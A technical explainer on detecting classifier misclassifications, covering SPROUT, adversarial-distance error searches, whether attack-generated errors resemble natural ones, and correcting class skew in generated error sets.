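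SPROUT computes eleven scores for each prediction. Some come from the classifier's probabilities, such as the highest one or how evenly they are spread. Others measure whether the classifier gives similar inputs the same class, or whether other classifiers trained on the same data agree on the answer. A random forest of 30 decision trees then combines the scores to determine whether to withhold the prediction.

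The random forest learned from real errors. Zoppi and colleagues ran eight kinds of classifier on 29 public datasets and recorded the scores and outcome of more than 13 million predictions. Because the forest uses only the scores, errors from one task can help it recognise errors in another. This eases the shortage of training errors without altering any inputs, even if the new classifier has made hardly any mistakes.

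They tested SPROUT with the same kinds of classifier on four other datasets. Errors that got past the wrapper always made up less than 10% of predictions, while some of the classifiers had error rates near 40% without it. The table shows a very good result and a weaker one, both on network traffic. All figures are shares of the classifier's total predictions.

| Classifier | Errors without SPROUT | Errors not withheld | Correct predictions withheld |
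|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.6% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 14.8% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

The decision tree's errors fell by half, but about 40% of the predictions that SPROUT withheld were correct.

SPROUT may help less with a highly accurate classifier. Scores based on other classifiers accounted for 87% of the total importance in the random forest, while the wrapped classifier's own probabilities accounted for 6%. If the other classifiers are more accurate than the wrapped one, their disagreement with it will reveal many of its errors, but the engineer could use one of them instead. If the wrapped classifier is the best available, disagreement will often mean that the others are wrong.

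The test datasets were also closely related to some of the training data. Both network-traffic datasets in the test came from a group of eleven, and the other nine were used for training. Most of the data was tabular, and Zoppi and colleagues left specialised image networks for future work.

Borrowed errors also don't show the new classifier's error rate, because the random forest's probabilities reflect how common errors were among the other classifiers' predictions.

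### Searching for more real errors

An engineer can instead look for natural errors in unlabelled data and pay people to label the most promising inputs. This can find errors that nobody thought to create. Bennette and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, which then labelled light-furred dogs as cats with high confidence.

Choosing the least confident predictions would miss such errors. To look for them, Bennette and colleagues compare how much change an input needs before its prediction flips with how much is typical at that level of confidence. They call the difference the Generalized Adversarial Distance:

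GAD(x) = MAE(x, A(x)) − F(p)

A(x) is an altered copy of x that gets a different prediction, made by attacking a surrogate of the classifier. MAE is the average absolute change per feature. F(p) is the typical change for predictions with confidence p, estimated by attacking every input in the unlabelled set and fitting a smooth curve to the results.

The table shows three made-up inputs.

| Input | Confidence | Change needed | Typical change | GAD |
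|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | 90% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 70% | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The search selects the inputs with the lowest values for labelling first, so it starts with A, whereas a search for low confidence would start with C. A needs much less change than other inputs classified with 90% confidence, and Bennette and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier is overconfident about it. The attack only helps choose which real input to label, and the altered copy never becomes training data.

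They measure success with the Standardized Discovery Ratio, which divides the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's confidence predicts:

SDR = (errors found) / Σ_q (1 − p_q)

The sum covers every labelled input q, and p_q is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for q. If people label 50 predictions that the classifier made with 90% confidence, the expected number of errors is 5. Finding 10 errors gives a ratio of 2.

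Bennette and colleagues tested the search on three classifiers deliberately trained on skewed data. Each search could label 50 of 250 inputs, all with confidence above 65%. They repeated the search 100 times and compared it with random selection and three earlier search methods.

| Task | Ratio for GAD | Ratio for the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Objective or subjective sentences | about 1 | below 1 |
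| Nasal or oral speech sounds | about 2 | mostly about 1, though one reached 2 later in the search |
| Two classes of yeast data | highest, but falling during the search | above 1 |

The sentence classifier was hardly overconfident in the searched class, so the method had little to find. On the speech sounds, the method found about twice as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied.

The yeast result is harder to interpret because that classifier was linear. In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary normally determines both the confidence and the size of the change needed to cross the boundary. Two inputs with the same confidence should therefore need the same size of change, which would make the GAD zero everywhere. The search probably ranked the yeast inputs by small inaccuracies in the fitted curve or the surrogate. The result on speech sounds is better evidence for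 the method because that classifier was nonlinear.

A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Labelling 50 predictions with 99% confidence and finding 3 errors gives a ratio of 6, while the 10 errors in the earlier example gave a ratio of 2. Bennette and colleagues' search had the highest ratios but didn't always find the most errors. A detector needs many training errors, although a few confident ones may be especially valuable if ordinary sampling rarely finds them.

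The main drawback of this approach is the amount of labelling it requires. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of inputs, even a search that found errors twice as fast as random sampling would need 25,000 labels to collect 3,000 errors. At one minute per label, that would take a specialist over 400 hours.

The engineer also can't use the errors from such a search to estimate how often the classifier fails, because the search picks inputs that are more likely to be wrong. If 12% of the selected predictions are errors, the overall error rate could still be 6% or lower. Estimating that rate requires labeling a separate random sample.

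## Whether attack-made errors resemble natural errors

Attacks can supply thousands of errors without new labels, but these errors help only if a detector trained on them also recognises natural ones. Whether it does depends on what the two kinds of error have in common, which researchers dispute.

Attack-made errors may resemble natural ones partly because classifiers rely on some non-robust features. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, describe these as patterns that help to predict a class but are easily disrupted by small alterations, and that people don't necessarily associate with the class. They cite a classifier that confidently labelled street lights against a blue sky as traffic lights, and suggest that features of the sky may have caused the error. An attack on another street light image might add a pattern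 that the classifier associates with traffic lights. A detector trained on the attacked image could then learn that the pattern often leads to errors, and flag unaltered images that contain it. Ford and colleagues also give a reason to expect a resemblance, arguing that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have a common cause.

The case against it starts with the detector's training data.

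### Learning to spot the alteration

Suppose the training set contains 40,000 correct predictions on unaltered images, 40,000 attack-made errors and 50 natural errors. A detector that only learned to recognise altered images would be right on everything except the 50 natural errors, an accuracy of 99.94%. In use, where nobody has altered the images, its estimated error probabilities would be as low as those of a detector trained without any errors, and it would miss every natural error.

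A network can learn this shortcut, because Metzen and colleagues trained their detector to do so. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, call the detector's results compelling but add that nobody knew how it would respond to random noise.

The usual control is to add images that someone has altered by the same amount but that the classifier still gets right, with the label 0. Alteration then no longer predicts the label. Engineers can get such images in several ways, each with its own weakness:

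- Failed attacks contain the right kind of pattern, but they tend to come from seeds far from the decision boundary.
- Random noise can match the size of an attack but lacks its structure, so the detector could still learn to recognise the structure.
- Subtracting the gradient step instead of adding it changes every pixel by the same amount and makes the correct class more likely. The resulting predictions may be unusually confident.
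- Bisection also supplies a correctly classified image, but a detector may be unable to tell it from the error just across the boundary.

The table shows what a perfect detector of errors and a perfect detector of alterations would do with four groups of test images.

| Test images | Detector of errors | Detector of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, classified correctly | passes | passes |
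| Unaltered, misclassified | flags | passes |
| Altered, classified correctly | passes | flags |
| Altered, misclassified | flags | flags |

A test that uses only the first and last groups can't distinguish between the two detectors.

An engineer could measure how much the shortcut matters by training one detector with the control images and one without, then testing both on natural errors. If the control images raised the AUROC from, say, 0.60 to 0.85, the detector trained without them was probably relying on signs of alteration. If the AUROC stayed at 0.60 even though the detector trained with them could separate altered errors from altered correct predictions, the attack-made errors would have to differ from natural ones in some other way. No published experiment appears to include this comparison.

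Feinman and colleagues ran part of this test. Their detector measures how densely training images from the predicted class surround an image in the space of the classifier's last hidden layer, and how much the classifier's output varies over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. They fitted a simple formula to these measurements on unaltered and attacked images, then tested how well it separated attacked images from a mix of unaltered images and images with random changes of similar size. The AUROC was 92.6% on handwritten digits, 90.2% on house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, so the detector was not just reacting to any alteration.

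However, Feinman and colleagues labeled each image in that test "attacked" or "not attacked", regardless of whether the classifier's prediction was right. The random changes lowered the house-number classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%, so it misclassified about a fifth of the noisy images, and the detector was supposed to label these errors "not attacked". They attacked only images that the classifier had classified correctly, and they didn't measure how many natural errors the detector would flag.

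### Whether attacks leave the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Real photographs occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of possible images. Moving along the manifold can gradually turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, which changes the true class. An attack changes the prediction but not the true class, so Feinman and colleagues assume that it must move the image off the manifold. A natural error is an unaltered input, so it lies on the manifold.

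Suppose the animal classifier takes a third measurement, w, which is zero for every real animal, and its score for "dog" is now 2v + 20w. Training never corrects the weight of 20, because w is zero in every training example. A cat at (3, 1) has scores of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Raising w to 0.25 lifts the "dog" score to 7 and changes the prediction, although the ears and muzzle are the same. A detector trained on such errors could learn to check only whether w is zero, which would catch every attack of this kind but no natural errors.

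Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photographs lies, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a dataset with a known manifold. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier decides whether the curve crosses itself. In SineNet, the version they analysed most closely, a program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers. Changing those numbers gives another valid curve, whose correct class the program can compute. Kindermans and Staats could therefore estimate how far an image was from the true boundary, where the correct class changes. The classifier's decision boundary, where its prediction changes, is separate.

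They trained a network on 66 million images and then attacked it in two ways. In the first, they changed the pixels directly. In the second, they changed the numbers that define the curve, which kept the images on the manifold, and then recomputed the correct class.

| Training and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Normal training, attack on the manifold | 94.8% |
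| Normal training, attack on the pixels | 12.86% |
| Training with noisy images, attack on the pixels | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold reduced the error rate from 87% to about 5%. The pixel attack was very hard to see, and the manifold attack used the most successful of the nine sizes tried.

The natural errors were mostly hard cases. Kindermans and Staats found that 53% of misclassified images were within the smallest distance they measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. The crossing in these curves was often hard for a person to spot. Pixel attacks succeeded on almost any image, and the resulting errors were no nearer the true boundary than ordinary images. If a detector were trained on these errors, its data would mostly be easy curves with a faint pattern added, labelled 1, and similar curves without the pattern, labelled 0. It might learn nothing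 about the hard curves that cause natural errors.

Errors from the on-manifold attack were more like natural errors. They were closer to the true boundary than ordinary images were, though still further away than natural errors. They were also much rarer, because the attack lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. But an attack that worked on 4% of 49,950 seeds would still produce about 2,000 errors, 40 times as many as the 50 natural errors in the earlier example.

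Training the classifier with noisy images had a similar effect. The pixel attacks that still succeeded produced errors about as close to the true boundary as natural errors. This suggests that attack-made errors may be more useful for a classifier that already resists small alterations, although Kindermans and Staats didn't train a detector on either kind of error.

Kindermans and Staats measure natural errors directly, but the results may differ for photographs. Their finding about hard cases applies to a network trained on 66 million images, far more than most classifiers get. When trained on only about 33,000 images, the network had an accuracy of 89.35%. Noise training also became less effective as images got larger. When they doubled the height and width of the images and kept the attack equally strong per pixel, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They note that earlier research had found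 noise training less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Signs that both kinds of error share

Attack-made errors could be useful if they and natural errors share some sign that correct predictions lack, even if the two kinds differ in other ways.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, looked for such a sign in how predictions change when someone alters the image harmlessly, for example by flipping it from left to right. They compared the class probabilities for an image x with those for its altered copy x̃:

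D(x) = Σ_k p_k(x) log [p_k(x) / p_k(x̃)]

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With two classes, a drop in confidence from 98% to 97% gives a score of 0.002, and a drop from 98% to 55% gives 0.50. The score needs no training, so it can't learn a shortcut from attacked images.

The table gives its AUROC for one ImageNet classifier. Under the top-5 rule, a prediction is wrong only if the true class is outside the classifier's five most likely classes.

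| Errors to detect | Softmax baseline | Divergence score | Network trained on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, ordinary rule | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| Natural, top-5 rule | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.884 |
| Untargeted attacks, top-5 rule | not given here | 0.966 | not tested |

The natural errors were harder to detect than the attack-made ones, although the score used the same left-to-right flip for both. On natural errors, the score improved on the softmax baseline by less than 0.02. An unstable prediction is therefore a sign of both kinds of error, but a much stronger sign of an attack. Kalita and Singh later found a similar imbalance with their own stability test.

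Bahat and colleagues also plotted the scores and found that attacked images were fairly well separated from natural errors. A detector trained only on correct predictions and attacked images could therefore misjudge natural errors. Suppose correct predictions typically score 0.01, natural errors 0.2 and attacked images 2. The detector might switch from "correct" to "wrong" at a score of about 1. It would then give most natural errors a low probability of error, though it would still rank them above correct predictions.

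The last column of the table gives results for a small network that Bahat and colleagues trained on a fifth of the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set. The classifier's top-5 accuracy was 95.5%, so the network had only about 450 top-5 errors to learn from, yet its AUROC was 0.061 higher than that of the divergence score. The network also used the class scores for several altered copies instead of a single number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of real errors. But it shows that a few hundred real errors can be enough to train a useful detector.

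Attack-made errors may differ from natural errors in their distance to the classifier's decision boundary. Yan and Weng found that natural errors tend to be closer to the boundary than correct predictions, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that images misclassified by a fully trained network are comparatively easy to push across it. Attack-made errors can be further away. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), the average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for unaltered ones. A detector trained on those attacks could learn to associate errors with greater distance, which is the opposite of the pattern in natural errors.

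Where an attack stops can also affect whether the classifier's output is more or less variable than it was for the seed image. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the same gradient attack on CIFAR-10, one that stopped as soon as the prediction changed and one that continued well past that point. The output became more variable for 83% of images from the first version but only 4% from the second. Natural errors tend to have lower confidence than correct predictions, so stopping near the decision boundary is probably better for training a detector of natural errors.

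### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

If detectors learn general signs of error from attacks, they should at least recognise errors from an attack they haven't seen. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested this by changing the loss that an attack tries to increase. Increasing cross-entropy makes the true class less likely and tends to push an input deep into a wrong class's region. Increasing Gini impurity, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, tends to leave the input near the decision boundary.

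The first test of both losses used a small artificial dataset with two overlapping groups of points. The table shows how accurately a detector distinguished attacked points from unaltered ones.

| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy attacks | Tested on Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attacks | 71% | 62% |
| Gini attacks | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Training on both attacks worked better than training on only the wrong one, but worse than training on only the right one. The dataset had just 600 points before the attacks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

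The same problem occurred with real images. Granese and colleagues trained Feinman and colleagues' detector on one type of attack on CIFAR-10 images and tested it on many types. For attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel, its AUROC was 64.8% when the attacks used cross-entropy and 53.7% when they used Gini impurity. When an image counted as detected only if the detector caught every successful attack on it, the average AUROC was 53.0%, close to chance.

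None of these tests included natural errors as a separate group. But if a detector has trouble recognising errors from a different attack, it may not recognise natural errors either. Stopping attacks at several depths would at least give the detector more varied examples.

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* did train on a mixture, with 700 examples each of several attacks, several kinds of out-of-distribution input and a set of images with black patches that caused errors. Its results on CIFAR-10 were very uneven:

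| Test errors | Softmax baseline AUROC | Trained detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with many steps | 14.4% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool attack | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Black patches | 67.6% | 69.8% |

The patched images are artificial, but they may resemble some natural errors, such as a misclassified picture of a partly hidden animal. The detector did only slightly better than softmax on these images, even though it had trained on 700 of them. Softmax did better than the detector on DeepFool errors, which have low confidence because DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. A detector may therefore learn little from errors at the boundary that the softmax baseline doesn't already provide.

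Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, came closest to training on black-box errors and testing on natural ones. They added random noise to correctly classified images until the classifier got them wrong. This is a crude black-box attack, since it requires only the predicted class. Their detector learned to separate these images from unaltered ones by the local gradient, which measures how strongly one layer's output affects the score of the predicted class. They report that it detected misclassified natural inputs at about 1.4 times the rate of existing methods, on average.

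This result is encouraging, because a detector that only recognised noise would miss errors on unaltered images. But some of the natural inputs were altered, since they included images with simulated weather as well as misclassified training images. The existing methods were designed to detect attacks, so a good one should not flag a natural error. A stronger test would compare AdvCheck with the softmax baseline and with the same detector trained on held-out natural errors. It would also replace random noise with attacks that search for the decision boundary, since noise usually has to be much larger than an attack's changes to alter a prediction.

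### Attacked images or generated ones

If attacks produce unrealistic errors, engineers could generate realistic images instead. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* compares the two approaches using ObsNet, the detector that estimates which pixels of a street scene a segmentation network has misclassified. The generator, Robusta, turns a map of labelled regions into an image. Its developers added outlines of unusual objects, labelled as cars, to the maps and had Robusta generate the scenes. ObsNet then learned from the segmentation network's errors on these images.

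| Dataset and measure | No attacks | Local attacks | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, AUROC | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| StreetHazards, false alarms at 95% recall | 16.7% | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| BDD Anomaly, AUROC | 87.7% | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| BDD Anomaly, false alarms at 95% recall | 19.5% | 21.7% | 14.5% |

Attacks raised AUROC by about half a point on each dataset and increased false alarms on BDD Anomaly. Generated images did better on every measure, with a nine-point gain in AUROC on BDD Anomaly.

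Another test on photographs of unexpected objects on roads partly reversed the order. ObsNet trained with attacks had a false-alarm rate of 26.7%, compared with 45.3% for a detector trained on generated images, but the second detector outlined whole objects better. The two detectors were different kinds of network, so the result doesn't depend only on the training images.

All three tests measure how well a detector finds out-of-distribution objects. Both the generated scenes and the test images contained strange objects, which could explain much of the gain. The tests don't show whether generated images would help with a familiar object that the classifier gets wrong. The study by Kindermans and Staats gives some reason to expect that they would, because its on-manifold attacks also worked by redrawing the image. But its program drew perfect examples, while a generator for photographs may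 leave traces that a detector could learn to recognise, just as it can learn to recognise an attack.

### Errors far from the decision boundary

Sampling at the boundary also can't produce errors far from it, such as the French bulldog at (3, 1). Pushing an attack that far in the animal example would make the label unreliable. With photographs, an attack can reach the same confidence by adding a faint pattern to a picture of a Labrador. But the picture still doesn't show the combination of upright ears and a flat face that causes the natural error, so the detector learns nothing about it.

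How often this matters depends on why the classifier fails. In the curve experiment, training data was plentiful and came from the same source as the test data, and most errors were close to the true boundary. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti list biased training data and changes in the data after deployment among the causes of high-confidence errors. The retinal scans in Kalita and Singh's tests fit this description, since drusen were much rarer in the training data than in the test data.

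Small perturbations may still change the classifier's prediction unusually easily for some of these confident errors. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti tested an earlier version of the Generalized Adversarial Distance search on image classifiers, using the Boundary Attack. The search found errors at a higher rate than the classifier's confidence implied, even after temperature scaling. This is evidence that sensitivity to attack can reveal natural errors that confidence misses. Sensitivity doesn't help detect the bulldog error, because the image's distance from the boundary is normal for the classifier's confidence in it.

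Detectors that were not trained on attacks also have trouble with hard natural images. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested several on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two collections of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and all of them performed much worse. The paper suggests that the main reason is the underlying model's vulnerability to attacks, which would mean that natural and attack-made errors share a cause. But the photographs also contain unusual views and unfamiliar objects, which could explain the drop even if the errors don't share a cause. Giving the paper's own detector more labelled examples of each class helped about as much on these photographs as on other datasets.

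An engineer can estimate what share of a particular classifier's natural errors boundary sampling is likely to cover. At an error rate of 6%, labelling about 3,300 held-out images yields 200 natural errors. The engineer can then run the same attack on each error to measure its distance from the decision boundary. If 150 are as close as the attack-made errors in the detector's training set and the other 50 are much further away, a quarter of the natural errors are of a kind missing from that training set.

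## How untargeted attacks skew the classes of the generated errors

A large set of generated errors could contain the wrong mix of classes even if each one looked just like a natural error. With an untargeted attack, the engineer doesn't choose which wrong classes enter the training set. The detector can learn from this mix because the classifier's scores and features reveal the predicted class. If most of the generated errors are wrong predictions of "cat", the detector will learn to distrust "cat", even if the classifier is usually right when it predicts "cat" in use.

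Suppose a classifier with three classes gets 2% of inputs wrong and predicts each class equally often. Its detector trains on 1,000 correct predictions, spread evenly over the classes, and 1,000 generated errors. The table shows what the detector would learn from the predicted class alone.

| Predicted class | Share of natural errors | Share of generated errors | Learned error probability | Real error probability |
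|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.024 |
| B | 30% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.018 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.018 |

For class B, the training set has 800 errors and 333 correct predictions, so 71% of its examples are errors. In use, 3,000 predictions would include 60 errors, of which 18 would be among the 1,000 predictions of B. Trained on this set, the detector rates B as three times as risky as A, although A is the riskier class in use.

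The estimates are also far too high overall, because half of the training examples are errors. Correcting for the overall error rate lowers them to about 4.7% for B and about 0.6% for A, but leaves them in the wrong order. If a person checked every prediction with an estimate above 2%, they would check all the predictions of B and none of A.

Testing the detector on more generated errors would hide the problem. This detector, which uses only the predicted class, would have an AUROC of 0.73 on generated errors and 0.48 on natural ones, slightly worse than chance. A real detector also uses the image, so its performance on natural errors would probably suffer less.

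### Where untargeted attacks end up

An untargeted attack usually stops in a class that the classifier already considers similar to the true one. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, explain this with the gradient that white-box attacks follow. For an image x of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ℓ(x) = Σ_{j≠y} p_j(x) · ∇(z_j(x) − z_y(x))

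Each term in the sum moves the image towards one wrong class j, weighted by that class's softmax probability. If the classifier gives a picture of a dog a 4% probability of "cat" and a 0.5% probability of "deer", the "cat" term has eight times the weight of the "deer" term. Each step towards "cat" raises its probability and therefore its weight. The published formula leaves out z_y, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

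Black-box attacks that use only labels don't follow this gradient, but searching for the smallest change also favours the nearest wrong class. Bisection gives the engineer more control over the class, because it usually ends in that of the second input, which the engineer chooses.

Two groups measured which wrong classes a model predicts after white-box attacks with many gradient steps. Hou and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images, and Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked handwritten digits. Both datasets have ten classes, so each of the nine wrong classes would get 11% of the errors if all were equally likely.

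| Data | True class | Predicted class after the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | dog | cat | almost half |
| CIFAR-10 | cat | dog | over 40% |
| Digits | 0 | 6 | 39.3% |
| Digits | 7 | 3 | 39.5% |

The closest measurement to a black-box attack is in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, where Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) altered images using one network's gradients and tested them on other networks, much as an engineer would with a surrogate. Of the 289,244 altered images that fooled another network, 71% were classified as one of the five classes that this network had ranked highest for the original image. Images of canines were misclassified as a different canine class 84.6% of the time, although only 13% of ImageNet's classes are canines. For arachnids, which have only nine of the thousand classes, the corresponding figure was 52.3%.

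How strongly the errors concentrate in a few classes depends on the network and the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) compares networks designed by automated search with an ordinary one. Under an attack that reduced every network's accuracy to zero, the ordinary network's errors spread across the remaining classes, while those of DENSER, one of the automatically designed networks, gathered in a few. Attacks that add one fixed pattern to every input can concentrate the errors even more. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), such attacks pushed a classifier of 24 radio signal types mainly towards one class.

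Natural errors also concentrate in similar classes, so some concentration is realistic. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, 67 of the 708 natural errors, or 9.5%, were dogs that the classifier labelled as cats. If an attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 seed and made the classifier label half of the dogs as cats, these errors would make up only 5% of the generated errors, because dogs are a tenth of the seeds. The comparison is rough because it involves two different networks, but it suggests that an untargeted attack can produce too small a share of these errors even when it often causes them.

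No published study appears to compare the classes of errors generated by untargeted black-box attacks with those of the same classifier's natural errors. The reversal in the three-class example is a risk derived from arithmetic, and nobody has shown how often it happens in practice.

### Which seeds become errors

The number of natural errors from a class depends on how common the class is and how often the classifier gets it wrong. The number of generated errors from it depends on how many of its inputs the classifier gets right and how often the attack works on those inputs. If the attack works on nearly all of them, an easy class produces as many errors as an equally common hard one.

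Limiting the size of the change or the number of queries favours seeds that are easy to push into another class. In Ozbulak and colleagues' counts, for example, canine seeds produced about 21 successful altered images each across all the attacks and networks, compared with about 12 for birds. Canines made up 13% of the seeds but 18% of the errors, probably because there are so many similar breeds a dog can be misclassified as. In the radio study, too, some true classes and some target classes were much easier to attack than others.

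Rare classes tend to be easy to attack because training pushes the decision boundary towards them. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, analyse two classes whose inputs follow bell curves. Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart and one class is 50 times as common as the other. By their formula, the best boundary is about three standard deviations from the common centre and one from the rare centre. The classifier misclassifies 0.15% of the common class and 15% of the rare one. An attack that can move an input by half a standard deviation succeeds on about 0.5% of the common seeds and 17% of the rare ones.

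Zhou and colleagues also prove that adversarial training with the same limit for both classes widens the gap between them. The same happens when the classes are equally common but one has more varied inputs, so balanced data doesn't guarantee equal robustness.

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, tested a classifier on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which a few classes have most of the images. After ordinary adversarial training, the classifier labelled 26.3% of attacked images correctly overall, but only 13.2% of those from rare classes. It assigned many of the attacked images from rare classes to common ones.

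Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, define the rare classes in similar tests as the 80% with the fewest images. If Zhao and colleagues used the same definition, their averages imply the following accuracies for the two most common classes:

| Test images | Eight rare classes | Two common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.3% | 97% |
| Attacked | 13.2% | 79% |

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 images of a common class and 100 of a rare one. At these rates, the classifier would make about 170 natural errors on the common class and 54 on the rare class, so the rare class would supply 24% of the natural errors. Attacking the correctly classified images would produce about 900 errors from the common class and 33 from the rare one. The rare class's share would drop to under 4% because it has so few seeds, even though each is nearly four times as likely to become an error.

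Both groups reduce the gap by changing how the classifier trains. Zhang and colleagues allow larger changes to images from rare classes and smaller changes to those from common ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on attacked rare-class images from 13.2% to 18.6%, and their own method raised it to 27.9%. An engineer who has to leave the classifier unchanged can't use either method.

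### Quotas for each pair of classes

An engineer can control the mix of errors by using targeted attacks and setting a quota for each pair of true and predicted classes. If cats that the classifier labels as dogs make up 5% of the natural errors, they should also make up 5% of the generated errors, or 150 out of 3,000.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, developed a similar method for a different purpose. Ordinary attacks on a classifier of spoken commands noticeably changed how often it predicted each class, which could alert a defender. To avoid this, their method chooses the target of each attack at random from a table T, where t_ij is the probability of sending an input of class i to class j. They choose T so that

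p · T = p̃

where p lists the original class frequencies and p̃ the desired ones. This equation fixes only how often each predicted class occurs. An engineer who wants quotas for pairs can fill in the table directly, setting t_ij to the share of class i's natural errors that the classifier labels j. The number of seeds from each class should then match that class's share of the natural errors.

Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones, and Vadillo and colleagues' method tries every target class for every input to see which ones it can reach. That takes eleven attacks per input with their twelve classes, and would take 999 with ImageNet's thousand. Trying only the target that the quota requires takes far fewer queries, but some of those attacks will fail.

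If the attack can't reach a target class within the limit, the method divides that class's probability among the remaining targets. Suppose the table assigns "cat" as the target for 60% of dogs and "truck" for 40%. If a dog can't be turned into a "truck" error within the limit, its target will always be "cat", so errors between dissimilar classes will still be too rare. Raising the limit would help, but it would make the labels less reliable.

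At moderate and loose limits, Vadillo and colleagues' three better versions came within 9 percentage points of the desired frequency in every class and were off by about 3 points on average. The researchers consider this a close match, but the average frequency with twelve classes is only 8%, so a 3-point difference could still bias a detector.

### Weights and small confusion matrices

Reweighting requires no new attacks. The engineer multiplies the loss on each generated error by its class's share of natural errors divided by that class's share of generated errors. In the three-class example, the weights are 4 for A, 0.375 for B and 3 for C. The learned probabilities become 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B and C, which is the right order.

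Large weights make the detector depend on fewer examples. The 1,000 weighted errors are equivalent to about 380 equally weighted ones, using the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Weighting also can't add frogs labelled as cats if the attack never produces any.

Quotas and weights both require a confusion matrix, a table that counts the natural errors for each pair of true and predicted classes. A matrix built from few errors may be badly wrong. With 50 natural errors, a class that really receives 40% of them could easily appear to receive anything from 26% to 54%. For a class that receives 30%, the range is 17% to 43%. Even without any attacks, the engineer might therefore conclude that B is riskier than A. Telling 40% from 30% with reasonable confidence takes about 265 errors, or 13,000 labelled inputs at an error rate of 2%.

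The full matrix is much harder to measure. Ten classes make 90 pairs of true and predicted class, so 50 errors leave most pairs with one error or none. Even Gogulapati's 708 errors average about eight per pair. A pair with no errors gets a quota of zero, so the detector trains on no errors of that kind, although they may just be uncommon.

An engineer can reduce the noise by adding a small number to every count, grouping similar classes or capping the weights. Zhao and colleagues describe similar noise in their measurements of each class's accuracy under attack, especially for rare classes. They average successive measurements and cap the resulting weights.

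The labelled errors in the matrix could also train the detector directly. Generated errors may still be worthwhile when there are few classes, because estimating three class shares takes far fewer labelled errors than training a network. With 90 pairs, the estimate takes many more errors, so much of this advantage disappears.

### One detector for each predicted class

A detector that judges only predictions of "cat" can't use the predicted class as a clue, because that class is always the same. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) describes a system with one detector for each class. The classifier predicts a class k, and detector k then decides whether the image is natural or attacked. In the basic version, detector k trains on natural images that the classifier assigns to k and on attacked images that the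 classifier wrongly assigns to k.

Splitting the data this way doesn't remove the skew by itself. In the three-class example, detector B would train on 800 errors and detector A on 100, each with 333 correct predictions. Their average estimates would again be 0.71 and 0.23. To compare predictions across classes, the engineer has to correct each detector using its class's natural error rate. That requires only one measured rate per class, whereas quotas for pairs require the whole confusion matrix.

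An engineer who only needs to decide which predictions to flag could use separate thresholds instead. Yin and colleagues recommend choosing each threshold based on the costs and benefits of its decisions, though they used one common threshold in their tests.

The other drawback is that each detector has less data to learn from. Detector A has only 100 errors, and ImageNet would need a thousand detectors. The true classes can also remain skewed within each predicted class. A "cat" detector trained mostly on attacked images of dogs may not recognise the error when the classifier labels a frog as a cat.

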